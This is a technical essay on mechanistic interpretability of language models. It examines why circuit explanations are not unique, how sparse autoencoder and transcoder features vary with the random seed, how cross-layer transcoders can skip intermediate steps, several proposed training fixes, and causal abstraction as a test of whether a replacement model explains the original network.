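In one search, researchers tried every combination of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for logic gates whose values matched the activations of the neurons in each circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The other search started from two candidate algorithms. It looked for neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as a step of one of the algorithms would, for every pair of inputs. It found 159 such mappings between algorithms and neurons, with at least one for each algorithm.

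Many interpretations can fit one circuit because a researcher has to choose which of a neuron's numerical activations count as true and which as false. In the sum network above, $s$ can be 0, 1 or 2. If anything above 0.5 counts as true, $s$ computes OR, and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes AND. In one of the networks that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, the same neuron can be read as NAND ("not both") with a threshold of −0.003 and as NOR ("neither") with a threshold of 0.321.

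As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but choosing the sparsest still didn't narrow them to one. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

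These counts overstate how much the explanations conflict. In an example from the paper's appendix, four of 56 formulas for XOR had valid mappings. Two of the four are

$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big).$$

One formula is the other with its intermediate values negated, and their mappings use the same neurons, so they predict the same result for any intervention on those neurons. In both formulas, the OR step (or its negation) can also map to either of two neurons. Each mapping may be correct about its own neuron, and the two conflict only if each implies that the other neuron isn't involved. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria under which an explanation would need a causal reason for leaving a component out.

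The circuit search is also more permissive than a good study of a language model would be, because its circuits only had to give the right answers and its interpretations weren't checked with interventions. The 159 mappings are more worrying because they did pass an intervention test. They come from a tiny network, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

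### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of the small language model Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. An algorithm paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

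Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available partner responded to characters inside longer words.

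The overlap fell when SAEs had more features or more active features per token, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, including the one by Braun and colleagues, found much more agreement. According to Paulo and Belrose, those studies found over 90% agreement, but for smaller SAEs that used ReLU.

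Transcoders vary with the seed too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their initial weights and looked for features with closely matching encoders and decoders. In a dictionary of one million features, only about 22,000 recurred. In most of their training setups, more than half of the recurring features were neuron features, which copy a single neuron of the original MLP. The features that don't depend on the seed are therefore largely those with a direct counterpart in the original network.

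Graphs are probably more stable than a recurrence rate of about 2% implies. Neuron features are active more often than their share of the dictionary would suggest, so recurring features should make up more than 2% of the nodes in a typical graph.

### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

Changing the dictionary's size changes a graph more predictably. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features appeared to become less general as the CLT grew.

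Splitting can also leave gaps in the general features. If a dictionary has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its feature for US cities may stop firing on those two. The graph for a prompt about Chicago would then contain a "US city" node that is missing from the graph for the same prompt about New York, even if the original network treats the two cities alike.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in their four-layer model by comparing dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 features. For PLTs, 57% of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one close counterpart in the larger one, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. When they gave their own weight-based method eight times as much capacity, only 2.7% of its parts had more than one close counterpart, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A larger number of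 transcoder features therefore doesn't show that the network has more separate mechanisms.

Grouping related features by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues do, makes graphs easier to compare, but it probably loses information and depends on the researcher's judgement. It is also hard to tell whether the same mechanism operates on two prompts when different members of the same group are active on each.

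### Different features in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can have no matching features and still describe the same activations. Suppose one seed learns three features that write along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns features that write

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

No feature in one dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none would pass a threshold of 0.7. Yet both dictionaries can represent the activation (1, 1, 0) exactly, the axis features with strengths 1, 1 and 0, and the others with strengths 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

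Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in real SAEs. The features that changed with the seed were concentrated in lower-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly detected rare surface forms of text and had little effect individually. Much of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from using different axes to describe the same subspace.

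Whether this also holds for graphs depends on the edges. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained eight pairs of SAEs on two neighbouring layers of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M. Here an edge measures how much a later feature's preactivation changes per unit of an earlier feature's activation. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the matrices of edges for two seeds. If every earlier feature's decoder in seed A is a combination of decoders in seed B, with weights $M$, and every later feature's encoder is a combination of encoders in seed B, with weights $N$, then

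$$W_A = N\,W_B\,M.$$

One graph is then an exact rewriting of the other. For example, suppose a feature in seed A writes 0.6 times what one feature in seed B writes plus 0.8 times what another writes. If those two seed B features have edges of 2 and 1 to a later feature that both seeds share, the seed A feature's edge to that later feature must be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

Real features fit such combinations only approximately. When Li paired features one to one, the edges from one seed reproduced 22% of the other seed's graph, measured by squared edge weights. Allowing combinations of features raised this to 57%. For edges between features active in the graph being reproduced, the figure was 85%, but it dropped to 47% when the other seed's graph included only its own active features, as attribution graphs do.

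Most of this drop came from features that narrowly missed being active. Li's SAEs keep the 32 highest-scoring features on each token. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a random 10%. In the example above, if the feature with weight 0.8 fell just below the cutoff, the reproduced edge would be 1.2 instead of 2.0. Even two runs with the same initial weights but a different data order showed almost as large a drop as runs with different seeds.

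Nodes near a cutoff can therefore appear in one graph and not in another for reasons that have little to do with the network. These nodes may also have little effect on the network's output. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. But in a test of subject-verb agreement on one pair, the features that became active accounted for only 8% of the change in the model's preference between verb forms.

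Li studied SAEs, so these figures apply to transcoders only by analogy. The JumpReLU function in Anthropic's CLTs also has a cutoff, which makes similar changes likely, but it doesn't fix the number of active features, so one feature can activate without displacing another.

### When two graphs conflict

Two graphs conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention. The intervention has to be a change to the original network's activations, because "suppress feature 7" means nothing in a dictionary without that feature. For a change $\delta$, let $R_1(\delta)$ and $R_2(\delta)$ be the two replacements' predictions for the logits or for activations in a later layer. If

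$$R_1(\delta) \approx R_2(\delta)$$

for every change a researcher cares about, the graphs are two descriptions of one mechanism. If the predictions differ for some $\delta$, at most one of them is right, and making that change in the original network tests both.

In each of three made-up graphs, a source adds 6 to an output. In the "broad" graph, the source gives one middle feature an activation of 2, and that feature adds 3 to the output per unit of activation. The "split" graph has two middle features, each with an activation of 1 and each adding 3 per unit. The "direct" graph has a single edge of 6 from the source to the output.

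| Change in the original network | Broad graph predicts | Split graph predicts | Direct graph predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove what the source writes | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Remove what the middle layer writes | −6 | −6 | 0 |

The broad and split graphs have different numbers of nodes but make the same predictions. The direct graph conflicts with both, but only in its prediction for the change to the middle layer. The CLT and PLT graphs for the MIT licence conflict in the same way, since only the PLT graph predicts that removing information about verb forms would make "sell" less likely.

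Splitting can still lead to conflicting predictions across prompts. If there is one broad "say during" feature, suppressing it should make "during" less likely on all twelve "during" prompts. With narrow features, a researcher who suppresses the one active on the first prompt has no reason to expect an effect on a prompt where it's inactive. To test which description is better, the researcher could remove the narrow feature's decoder direction from the original network's activations on all twelve prompts. If "during" became less likely on every one, the network probably uses a common direction that the dictionary has divided.

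### How much agreement between replacements is worth

If several replacements lead to the same graph, the result probably isn't an accident of one random seed. But replacements trained with the same objective can all be wrong in the same way.

Suppose a CLT graph lacks some intermediate step, and a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that the original network has the step or doesn't. Suppose also that CLTs never show a step that doesn't exist, and that they miss 30% of the steps that do. One CLT without the step raises the probability that it's absent from 50% to

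$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.3} = 77\%.$$

If misses were independent, five CLTs with different seeds would raise it to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.3^5} = 99.8\%.$$

But if a CLT misses a step because its loss rewards skipping it, CLTs trained from different seeds will tend to miss the same steps. If they always miss the same steps, five CLTs provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 77%.

The training data can cause shared mistakes too. Olah's transcoder learned a false datapoint feature because one input was repeated so often, and a transcoder trained from a new seed would probably learn it again. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired most often tended to be shared by all nine SAEs. A feature for a common phrase might therefore recur in every run even if the original network has no mechanism for that phrase. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds to build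 more stable SAEs that explained as much variance, but pooling can't remove an error shared by all the runs.

Repeatability is also a poor way to rank methods by faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues' weight-based method held up much better than end-to-end transcoders across evaluation protocols, yet the vectors it found had an average similarity of only about 0.5 between seeds, well below that of PLTs trained on local reconstruction. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these similarities matter. They think a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions, in which case two runs could find different decompositions and both be right.

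Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different biases. CLTs tend to skip steps and PLTs may add them, so a step that appears in both graphs is more credible than one that appears in two CLT graphs. But CLTs and PLTs both favour sparse features, are trained on the same kind of data and usually leave attention patterns unexplained, so their agreement does little to rule out errors that come from those choices.

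A match with something that the replacement's training didn't produce is even better evidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron features recur across seeds and also correspond to neurons whose weights a researcher can read in the original network. Most other features lack such a check, so a researcher has to test them by intervention even if they appear in every run. Conflicts between replacements can help researchers choose interventions, because if two graphs predict different results for the same intervention, running it will show that at least one graph is wrong.

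## Training objectives and constraints meant to secure the right mechanism

Interventions can show that a replacement takes the wrong steps, but only after researchers have trained it. Several proposals would change the training to make the right steps more likely. Matching Jacobians does this within one layer, and a downstream reconstruction loss keeps later activations close to the original's. Other proposals penalize cross-layer features more heavily, restrict the form of the replacement, or train it on the original network's responses to changes. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of them stops a language model's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) from skipping steps.

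### Charging for every decoder

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* attributes skipped steps to a sparsity penalty that increases too little when a feature uses extra decoders. To make it increase more, Lange and colleagues propose summing the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers instead of using the length of the concatenated vector. They consider this the most promising fix to try next but had not trained a cross-layer transcoder with it.

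A commenter on their post had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3, and saw little difference in how L0 varied across layers. The comment mentions a coefficient inside the tanh, so the sum was probably inside it too. In that case the change could hardly have worked, because tanh never exceeds 1 and a single feature therefore never costs more than $\lambda$. With $c = 1$, activations of 1 and decoders of length 1, the costs in units of $\lambda$ are:

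| Layers written to | Combined length inside tanh | Summed lengths inside tanh | Separate tanh for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.62 |

The last column also gives the penalty for using a separate feature for each layer. Summing inside the tanh raises the penalty for a second decoder from 0.13 to 0.20, but a new feature still adds 0.76. At ten layers, the two ways of measuring length give almost the same penalty.

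A smaller $c$ would help, because tanh is nearly linear close to zero. With $c = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.197 for one feature with two decoders and 0.199 for two features. But the penalty would then depend on the size of the activations and no longer roughly count active features. The commenter also found that summing widened the range of decoder norms, which made the coefficient harder to set. Summing would itself contribute to this, because a feature with unit decoders for 36 layers has a combined length of 6 but a summed length of 36. A coefficient that suits features with one decoder may therefore put features with many decoders far into the flat part of the tanh curve.

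Applying tanh to each layer separately would remove the discount:

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

This needs almost no extra computation, but it would also remove the reward for correct merging. A feature that replaced ten copies of "Copenhagen" would incur the same total penalty as the ten copies. It wouldn't penalize shortcuts either. In the Boolean network, one feature that writes both layers' results on a true input would incur the same penalty as two features, one for each layer's results. If reconstruction were also equal, a shortcut could survive training unnoticed.

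The commenter's result is also a limited test, because L0 can be uneven in a CLT that merges concepts correctly. Checking for missing steps would have been more informative.

### Limiting how far features write

Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to nearby layers, for example a window of five, which would reduce the compute needed for training. A full CLT for an 80-layer network has 3,240 decoder matrices, whereas one with a five-layer window, counting the feature's own layer, has 390. Zhuo and colleagues write that they could not scale their CLTs further because each training run needed too much compute.

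A window would make the graph longer, because a concept that persists through 36 layers would need at least eight features instead of one. It also would not prevent shortcuts that fit inside it, including the one in the Boolean network, whose two steps are in neighbouring layers. A late feature could still read "Dallas" directly from the residual stream and write "Austin", as a per-layer transcoder (PLT) feature can. Lange and colleagues present the window as a way to prevent the worst failures, not as a guarantee, and they had not tested it.

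### Evening out the features

They also suggest penalizing large differences in L0 between layers, but warn that this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does very little.

Zhuo and colleagues provide some evidence on the drawbacks of this penalty, although they were studying reconstruction rather than skipped steps. One of their CLTs divided its active features equally among layers, which is the strictest possible version of the penalty. The table compares that CLT with the one that could divide the same total freely.

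| | Equal division | Free division |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, averaged over layers | 27.64% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |
| Completeness score | 0.894 | 0.902 |

Averaged over 100 prompts, equal division made reconstruction worse in 27 of the 36 layers but improved it in the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points. So the harm to reconstruction is modest, and the extra features in the late layers do help with reconstruction. This doesn't show that they restore missing steps, because extra features would probably improve reconstruction in any layer.

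A shortcut can also go undetected when the layers have equal numbers of active features. In the Boolean network, a first-layer feature could write 99% of the final result and a second-layer feature the remaining 1%. Both layers would have an active feature, but the graph would still attribute almost all of the result to the shortcut.

### Rewarding features that follow neurons

Lange and colleagues' most direct suggestion is an auxiliary loss that rewards features for correlating with the activations of real neurons in the same layer. For the Boolean network, this would encourage a second-layer feature that fires when neuron $i$ does. Training would require recording neuron activations as well as MLP outputs, which takes more storage but no new kind of computation. They had not tried this loss either. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features resembling single neurons account for most of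 a transcoder's Jacobian similarity, which gives the idea some indirect support.

Rewarding correlation alone is not enough, because the usual penalty does not apply to a feature that writes nothing. A CLT could get the reward with a feature that follows $i$ perfectly but has no effect, while a first-layer feature still writes the result. The loss would have to reward what the feature writes as well as when it fires. In a language model, it would also have to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, where following one neuron may be the wrong goal.

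Researchers could instead train directly on a score calculated from the attribution graph. *CLT-Forge* tried this with the replacement score and reports unstable, noisy results. Even a stable version might not improve faithfulness, because leaving out steps can raise the replacement score.

### Splitting the real weights

Researchers can also restrict the form of the replacement. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a model made of CLTs and sparse autoencoders for attention outputs. It can run in the usual way or in a mode that masks most connections between features, so each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This should make circuits easier to read, but it constrains connections between the replacement's own features, so a shortcut that replaces a long chain with one edge would easily satisfy the constraint.

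Adversarial parameter decomposition is the weight-based method that Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire compared with transcoders. It covers attention layers as well as MLPs, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and a remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$. Each part has rank one, which means that it reads along a single direction $v_c$ and writes along a single direction $u_c$. Training keeps the remainder small.
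2. Train a second network to give every part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on every token.
3. Multiply each part by a mask $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays in full. A part with importance 0 can stay, disappear or be partly removed.
4. Run the original architecture with the masked weights and penalize the KL divergence from the original output. Some masks use random values of $r_c$, and others use values that an optimizer has chosen to make the output as wrong as possible.
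5. Penalize high importance values, so that few parts count as important on any token, with an additional penalty for parts that are important often.

Step 4 requires that researchers can remove the unimportant parts in any combination without changing the output. Suppose that on some input, part A raises a logit by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so training could label both as unimportant if the test only removed all the unimportant parts together. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter rule.

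The rule also excludes a lookup table. Without the rule, training could produce a separate part for each input, which gives the right output when all the other parts are removed, and a final part that makes the sum of the parts equal the real weights. These parts would not explain anything about how the network works, and they would fail the stricter test because leaving some of the other parts in place would disrupt the output.

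Removing parts at random rarely produces the worst combination. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each change a logit by 0.1, half of them upward and half downward. With random masks, the total typically varies by about 0.3. An optimizer that keeps all the upward parts and removes all the downward ones changes the logit by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without such an optimizer, they could find combinations that made the reconstruction worse than random.

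### What the decomposition achieved

Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important on each token. The original model had a cross-entropy of 2.71. Random masks raised this to 2.84, and keeping only the parts with importance above zero raised it to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. So the important parts alone reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lose a good deal of what it learned late in training.

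The next test gave the optimizer more steps to search for damaging masks:

| Optimization steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, removing only parts labelled unimportant raises the divergence far above that.

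Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to be robust to the removals that researchers would realistically make, rather than to every possible removal. For example, someone who removed the parts used for biology would want the model to behave normally on other subjects. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, but an optimizer can choose removals that make the noise add up, as in the example with 100 parts. Calling all those circuits important would make the description much longer for little benefit.

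Their test applied the same values of $r_c$ to a whole batch of 128 text sequences, about 65,000 tokens, so that the optimizer couldn't tailor them to each input. That makes it harder to dismiss the failure at 160 steps as harmless noise. They also expect that much greater robustness is possible, though they haven't settled how much is enough.

The parts belong to the original weights, so researchers can test them without translating a feature into a change in activations. In one circuit for closing angle brackets, removing one part lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In another experiment, changing what one part writes made the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. This edit shows that the part controls the predicted behaviour, although Bushnaq and colleagues chose a task that suited their method,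 and a conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects.

The method requires a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that assigns importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training used about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder in the same study. Applying the method to a large language model would take considerable work.

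Each part stays within its own weight matrix, so it can't write directly to a later layer's MLP output, as a CLT feature can. The method can still leave out duplicate mechanisms, as parameter decomposition did in the toy network built with redundant ones. It also doesn't explain how the parts interact inside the neurons' nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their graphs as attribution graphs, which track influence but don't contain enough information to compute the output.

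### Training on responses to changes

Researchers who judge a replacement by how it responds to perturbations could also train it to respond correctly. *CAuSE* (2025) takes a similar approach to explaining classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. It trains a second classifier to match the original under interchange interventions.

The method comes with an argument that the two classifiers' outputs will match after such interventions. But the argument assumes that training has made them equivalent, and part of it covers only internal states that some real input would produce. It also relies on the classifiers having the same structure. A transcoder has a different structure from the MLP it replaces, so researchers would have to make the swaps in the residual stream, which both models share, and penalize

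$$\|\Delta_{\text{rep}}-\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2,$$

the squared difference between their later responses.

This would penalize the shortcut in the Boolean network. Suppose a researcher runs one input but replaces the first layer's results with those from another input, chosen at random. The original's second layer reads the replaced values, so its answer follows the second input. The CLT's shortcut feature has already read the first input and writes that input's answer. A quarter of the 16 inputs are true, so the two answers differ in

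$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 37.5\%$$

of swaps. The shortcut would fail often, even though it matches every activation on ordinary inputs.

Unlike a limit on decoders, this training wouldn't discourage a CLT from merging two layers that build a feature in parallel, because changing one layer's output in the original network wouldn't affect the other's. It would discourage merging layers that amplify a feature in sequence, since each layer depends on the one before. Graphs of these sequences would be longer, but they would show a real dependence.

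Each swap would need extra runs of both models, and the loss would penalize only the kinds of mismatch that the chosen swaps reveal. Researchers would also need different interventions for evaluation, because a replacement trained on one kind of swap may do well on that kind and still respond incorrectly to others. No published study appears to have trained a language model's transcoders this way.

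### Changing the original network

Researchers could instead design the original network so that a readable replacement fits it more easily. Korznikov and colleagues' children's-story model, which has sparse MLPs, comes close to this. At that scale, the sparsity constraint reduced accuracy only slightly.

A transcoder trained on a network with sparse neurons didn't recover all of them, although it could have copied them exactly. In such a network, researchers would do better to read the neurons directly, without a replacement model.

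This approach requires training a new network, so it can't explain one already in use. Fine-tuning an existing network to fit its transcoder would take less compute, but apparently no one has published an attempt. Fine-tuning could also change the mechanism while leaving the outputs almost the same, so researchers would have to show that the altered network still computes as the original did.

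## Does explaining the replacement explain the original network?

No training method yet guarantees that a replacement takes the same steps as the original network. Researchers therefore have to decide how much a circuit in an imperfect replacement explains about the original, and their answers depend partly on what they require of an explanation.

### The argument that it doesn't

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

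1. A mechanistic explanation of a system must cite parts that the system has and operations that it performs.
2. The features in a replacement circuit are parts of a different system.
3. So the circuit doesn't explain the original network.

The requirement about parts comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components or activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations between those components. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that such an explanation should run from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. A circuit that linked Dallas directly to Austin would fail this standard if the network used Texas as an intermediate step.

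Other work also supports the claim that features belong to a different system. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that most interpretations of language models are "not direct interpretations of the model", because researchers derive them from a stand-in. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that transcoders are much wider than the layers they replace and often use different nonlinear units, so they can perform computations that the original architecture couldn't represent.

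This premise is only partly true of a transcoder feature. The feature belongs to the replacement, but its decoder vector is a direction in the original network's residual stream, so it can correspond to something in the original. Olah thinks the danger begins when features model computation and not just representation. The premise therefore holds better for the edges between features than for single features.

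Bushnaq and colleagues raise a separate objection, which is that a full explanation should be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's, and an attribution graph shows only influence. Suppose that nodes $A$ and $B$ both equal 1, and compare

$$A + B \qquad \text{and} \qquad AB + 1.$$

Both functions give 2, and both have a derivative of 1 with respect to each node, so a graph based on derivatives would be the same for both. But setting both nodes to zero gives 0 for one function and 1 for the other.

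This objection applies only partly to a transcoder graph. If the graph is unpruned and no inactive feature switches on, researchers can use its edges and the features' thresholds to work out how the local replacement model would respond to a change. This gives them an algorithm that the replacement uses, but the original network may not use the same one.

### Explanations that might be true

A circuit that fails as an explanation may still describe a mechanism that the network could have. *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe how a mechanism might produce a phenomenon, from how-actually models, which describe how it does. A well-known case is the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical signals in nerve cells. The equations predicted the signals accurately, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this was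 no evidence for the particular mechanism they had in mind.

Rudin (2019) made a similar criticism of surrogate models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. These are simple models that researchers fit to the predictions of a complicated model and then offer as its explanation. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could copy most of the predictions. Someone who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the original model uses race as an input.

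Rudin also argues that no surrogate can be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original and nobody would need the original. This argument is less convincing, because a description can be accurate and still leave out detail. For example, a program's source code correctly describes what the compiled version does and is much easier to read. The race example is harder to answer. Transcoders, unlike the surrogates Rudin discusses, have to match the activations of every layer, but shortcut features show that they can still be wrong in the same way.

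Her solution is to use an interpretable model from the start. If researchers deployed a replacement model in place of the original, its circuits would explain its outputs by definition. At present, those outputs would probably be much worse than the original's.

Three made-up cases help to compare the positions in this dispute:

- **Repeated addition:** The original multiplies by the school method. The replacement adds one number repeatedly, and only the outputs match.
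- **Skipped step:** The original goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and the replacement goes from Dallas to Austin. Researchers have swapped the city and suppressed the request for a capital, and the replacement predicted every result. Nobody has tried changing Texas. (In the real experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers did.)
- **Merged copies:** Two layers of the original each write "Copenhagen" after reading the token, and the replacement has one feature that writes both.

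Read strictly, the sceptical argument rules out all three replacements. That seems right for repeated addition and the skipped step, which are both how-possibly models. It seems too strict for the merged copies, because that replacement correctly describes what the layers read and write, and treats two parts with the same role as one. A good account of explanation should allow the merged copies and rule out the skipped step.

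### When a simpler model is true of a network

Causal abstraction is the main attempt to explain when a simpler model explains a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers in one sense already know every cause inside a network, because they have all of its weights and activations. But nobody can understand an explanation at that level of detail. A simpler model can explain the network if interventions on the model correspond to interventions on the network and have corresponding effects.

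Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the original network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler model. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the model, and let $\omega$ translate interventions in the same way. The condition, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

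for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simpler model. Both routes must lead to the same state. In constructive abstraction, a stricter version, each variable in the simpler model stands for its own group of variables in the network, and the model may ignore the remaining ones.

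The Boolean network for $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ has a simple constructive abstraction. The variable $P$ stands for neurons $e$ and $f$ and is true when either is 1. $Q$ stands for $g$ and $h$ in the same way, and $I$ stands for the final neuron $i$. In this two-step model, $I$ is true when $P$ and $Q$ are both true.

The CLT for this network computed the final answer from the inputs, and there are two ways to turn its account into a simpler model. One keeps $P$ and $Q$ as variables that have no effect on $I$. The other leaves them out. On the true input (1, −1, −1, 1), the models give these values for $I$:

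| Intervention | Original network | Two-step model | Shortcut with $P$ and $Q$ | Shortcut without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | true | true | true |
| Change $c$ to 1 | false | false | false | false |
| Set $g$ and $h$ to 0 | false | false | true | no counterpart |

The shortcut that includes $P$ and $Q$ fails the condition because it incorrectly predicts what happens when $Q$ changes. The shortcut without them passes only because it has no variable for the missing step. So a researcher can correctly read the same CLT graph as showing that these inputs lead to this answer, but would be wrong to read it as showing that nothing in between matters.

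Repeated addition works the same way. If the simpler model has only two variables, the input and the output, the replacement passes, but the model explains nothing about the steps. The replacement fails if its running totals also count as variables and have to correspond to something in the network.

The merged Copenhagen feature counts as a real explanation of the network's internals. It stands for two variables, one for each layer's output, and the translation covers only states in which both hold the same city. Changing the feature to "Zagreb" corresponds to changing both layers' outputs at once, after which the rest of the network responds as the replacement model predicts. The condition would allow this merger even if the later layer amplified what the earlier one wrote, since an intervention sets both variables. The merged feature can't predict the effect of changing one layer alone,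 because the translation doesn't cover states in which the two variables hold different cities.

Causal abstraction therefore answers the sceptical argument by letting a group of parts count as one part. It helps less with the skipped step in the Dallas case, because its condition covers every intervention that has a translation and researchers have tried only some of them. If Texas is among the variables, the replacement violates the condition even though it has passed every test so far.

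### When any translation will do

The condition depends on the choice of $\tau$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on how complicated the translation can be, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
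- every output is reachable from some activation in each layer
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order

These assumptions are fairly mild. The result holds because a sufficiently complicated translation can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention, and return an activation that makes the network produce that output.

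Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. In one task, a language model completes a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. The researchers swapped the supposed value of this variable between sentences and measured how often the network's answer changed as the algorithm required. With nonlinear translations, the match was nearly perfect even in untrained Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task.

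An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how a free choice of translation can hide a shortcut. One circuit checks whether two inputs are equal ($B_1$), whether two others are equal ($B_2$), and then whether those results agree ($D$). A second circuit computes $B_1$ and $D$ in its middle layer and copies $D$ in its last layer. $D$ is true exactly when $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree, so we can recover $B_2$ by checking whether $B_1$ and $D$ agree. With this translation, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm, even though it computes the answer a step earlier.

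However, the required interventions are odd. To make $B_1$ true in the early-answer circuit, a researcher has to fix its value and also rewrite the rule for $D$ so that it depends only on the second pair of inputs. A shortcut feature also holds the answer a step early, and a researcher who allowed interventions like this could count that feature as faithful.

One response is to permit only simple translations. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear ones where researchers have reason to think the network represents the relevant information linearly. In their largest Pythia model, linear translations became more successful during training, roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex nonlinear translation succeeded from the beginning. They find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Some small networks do represent information nonlinearly, so permitting only linear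 translations could also cause researchers to miss real mechanisms.

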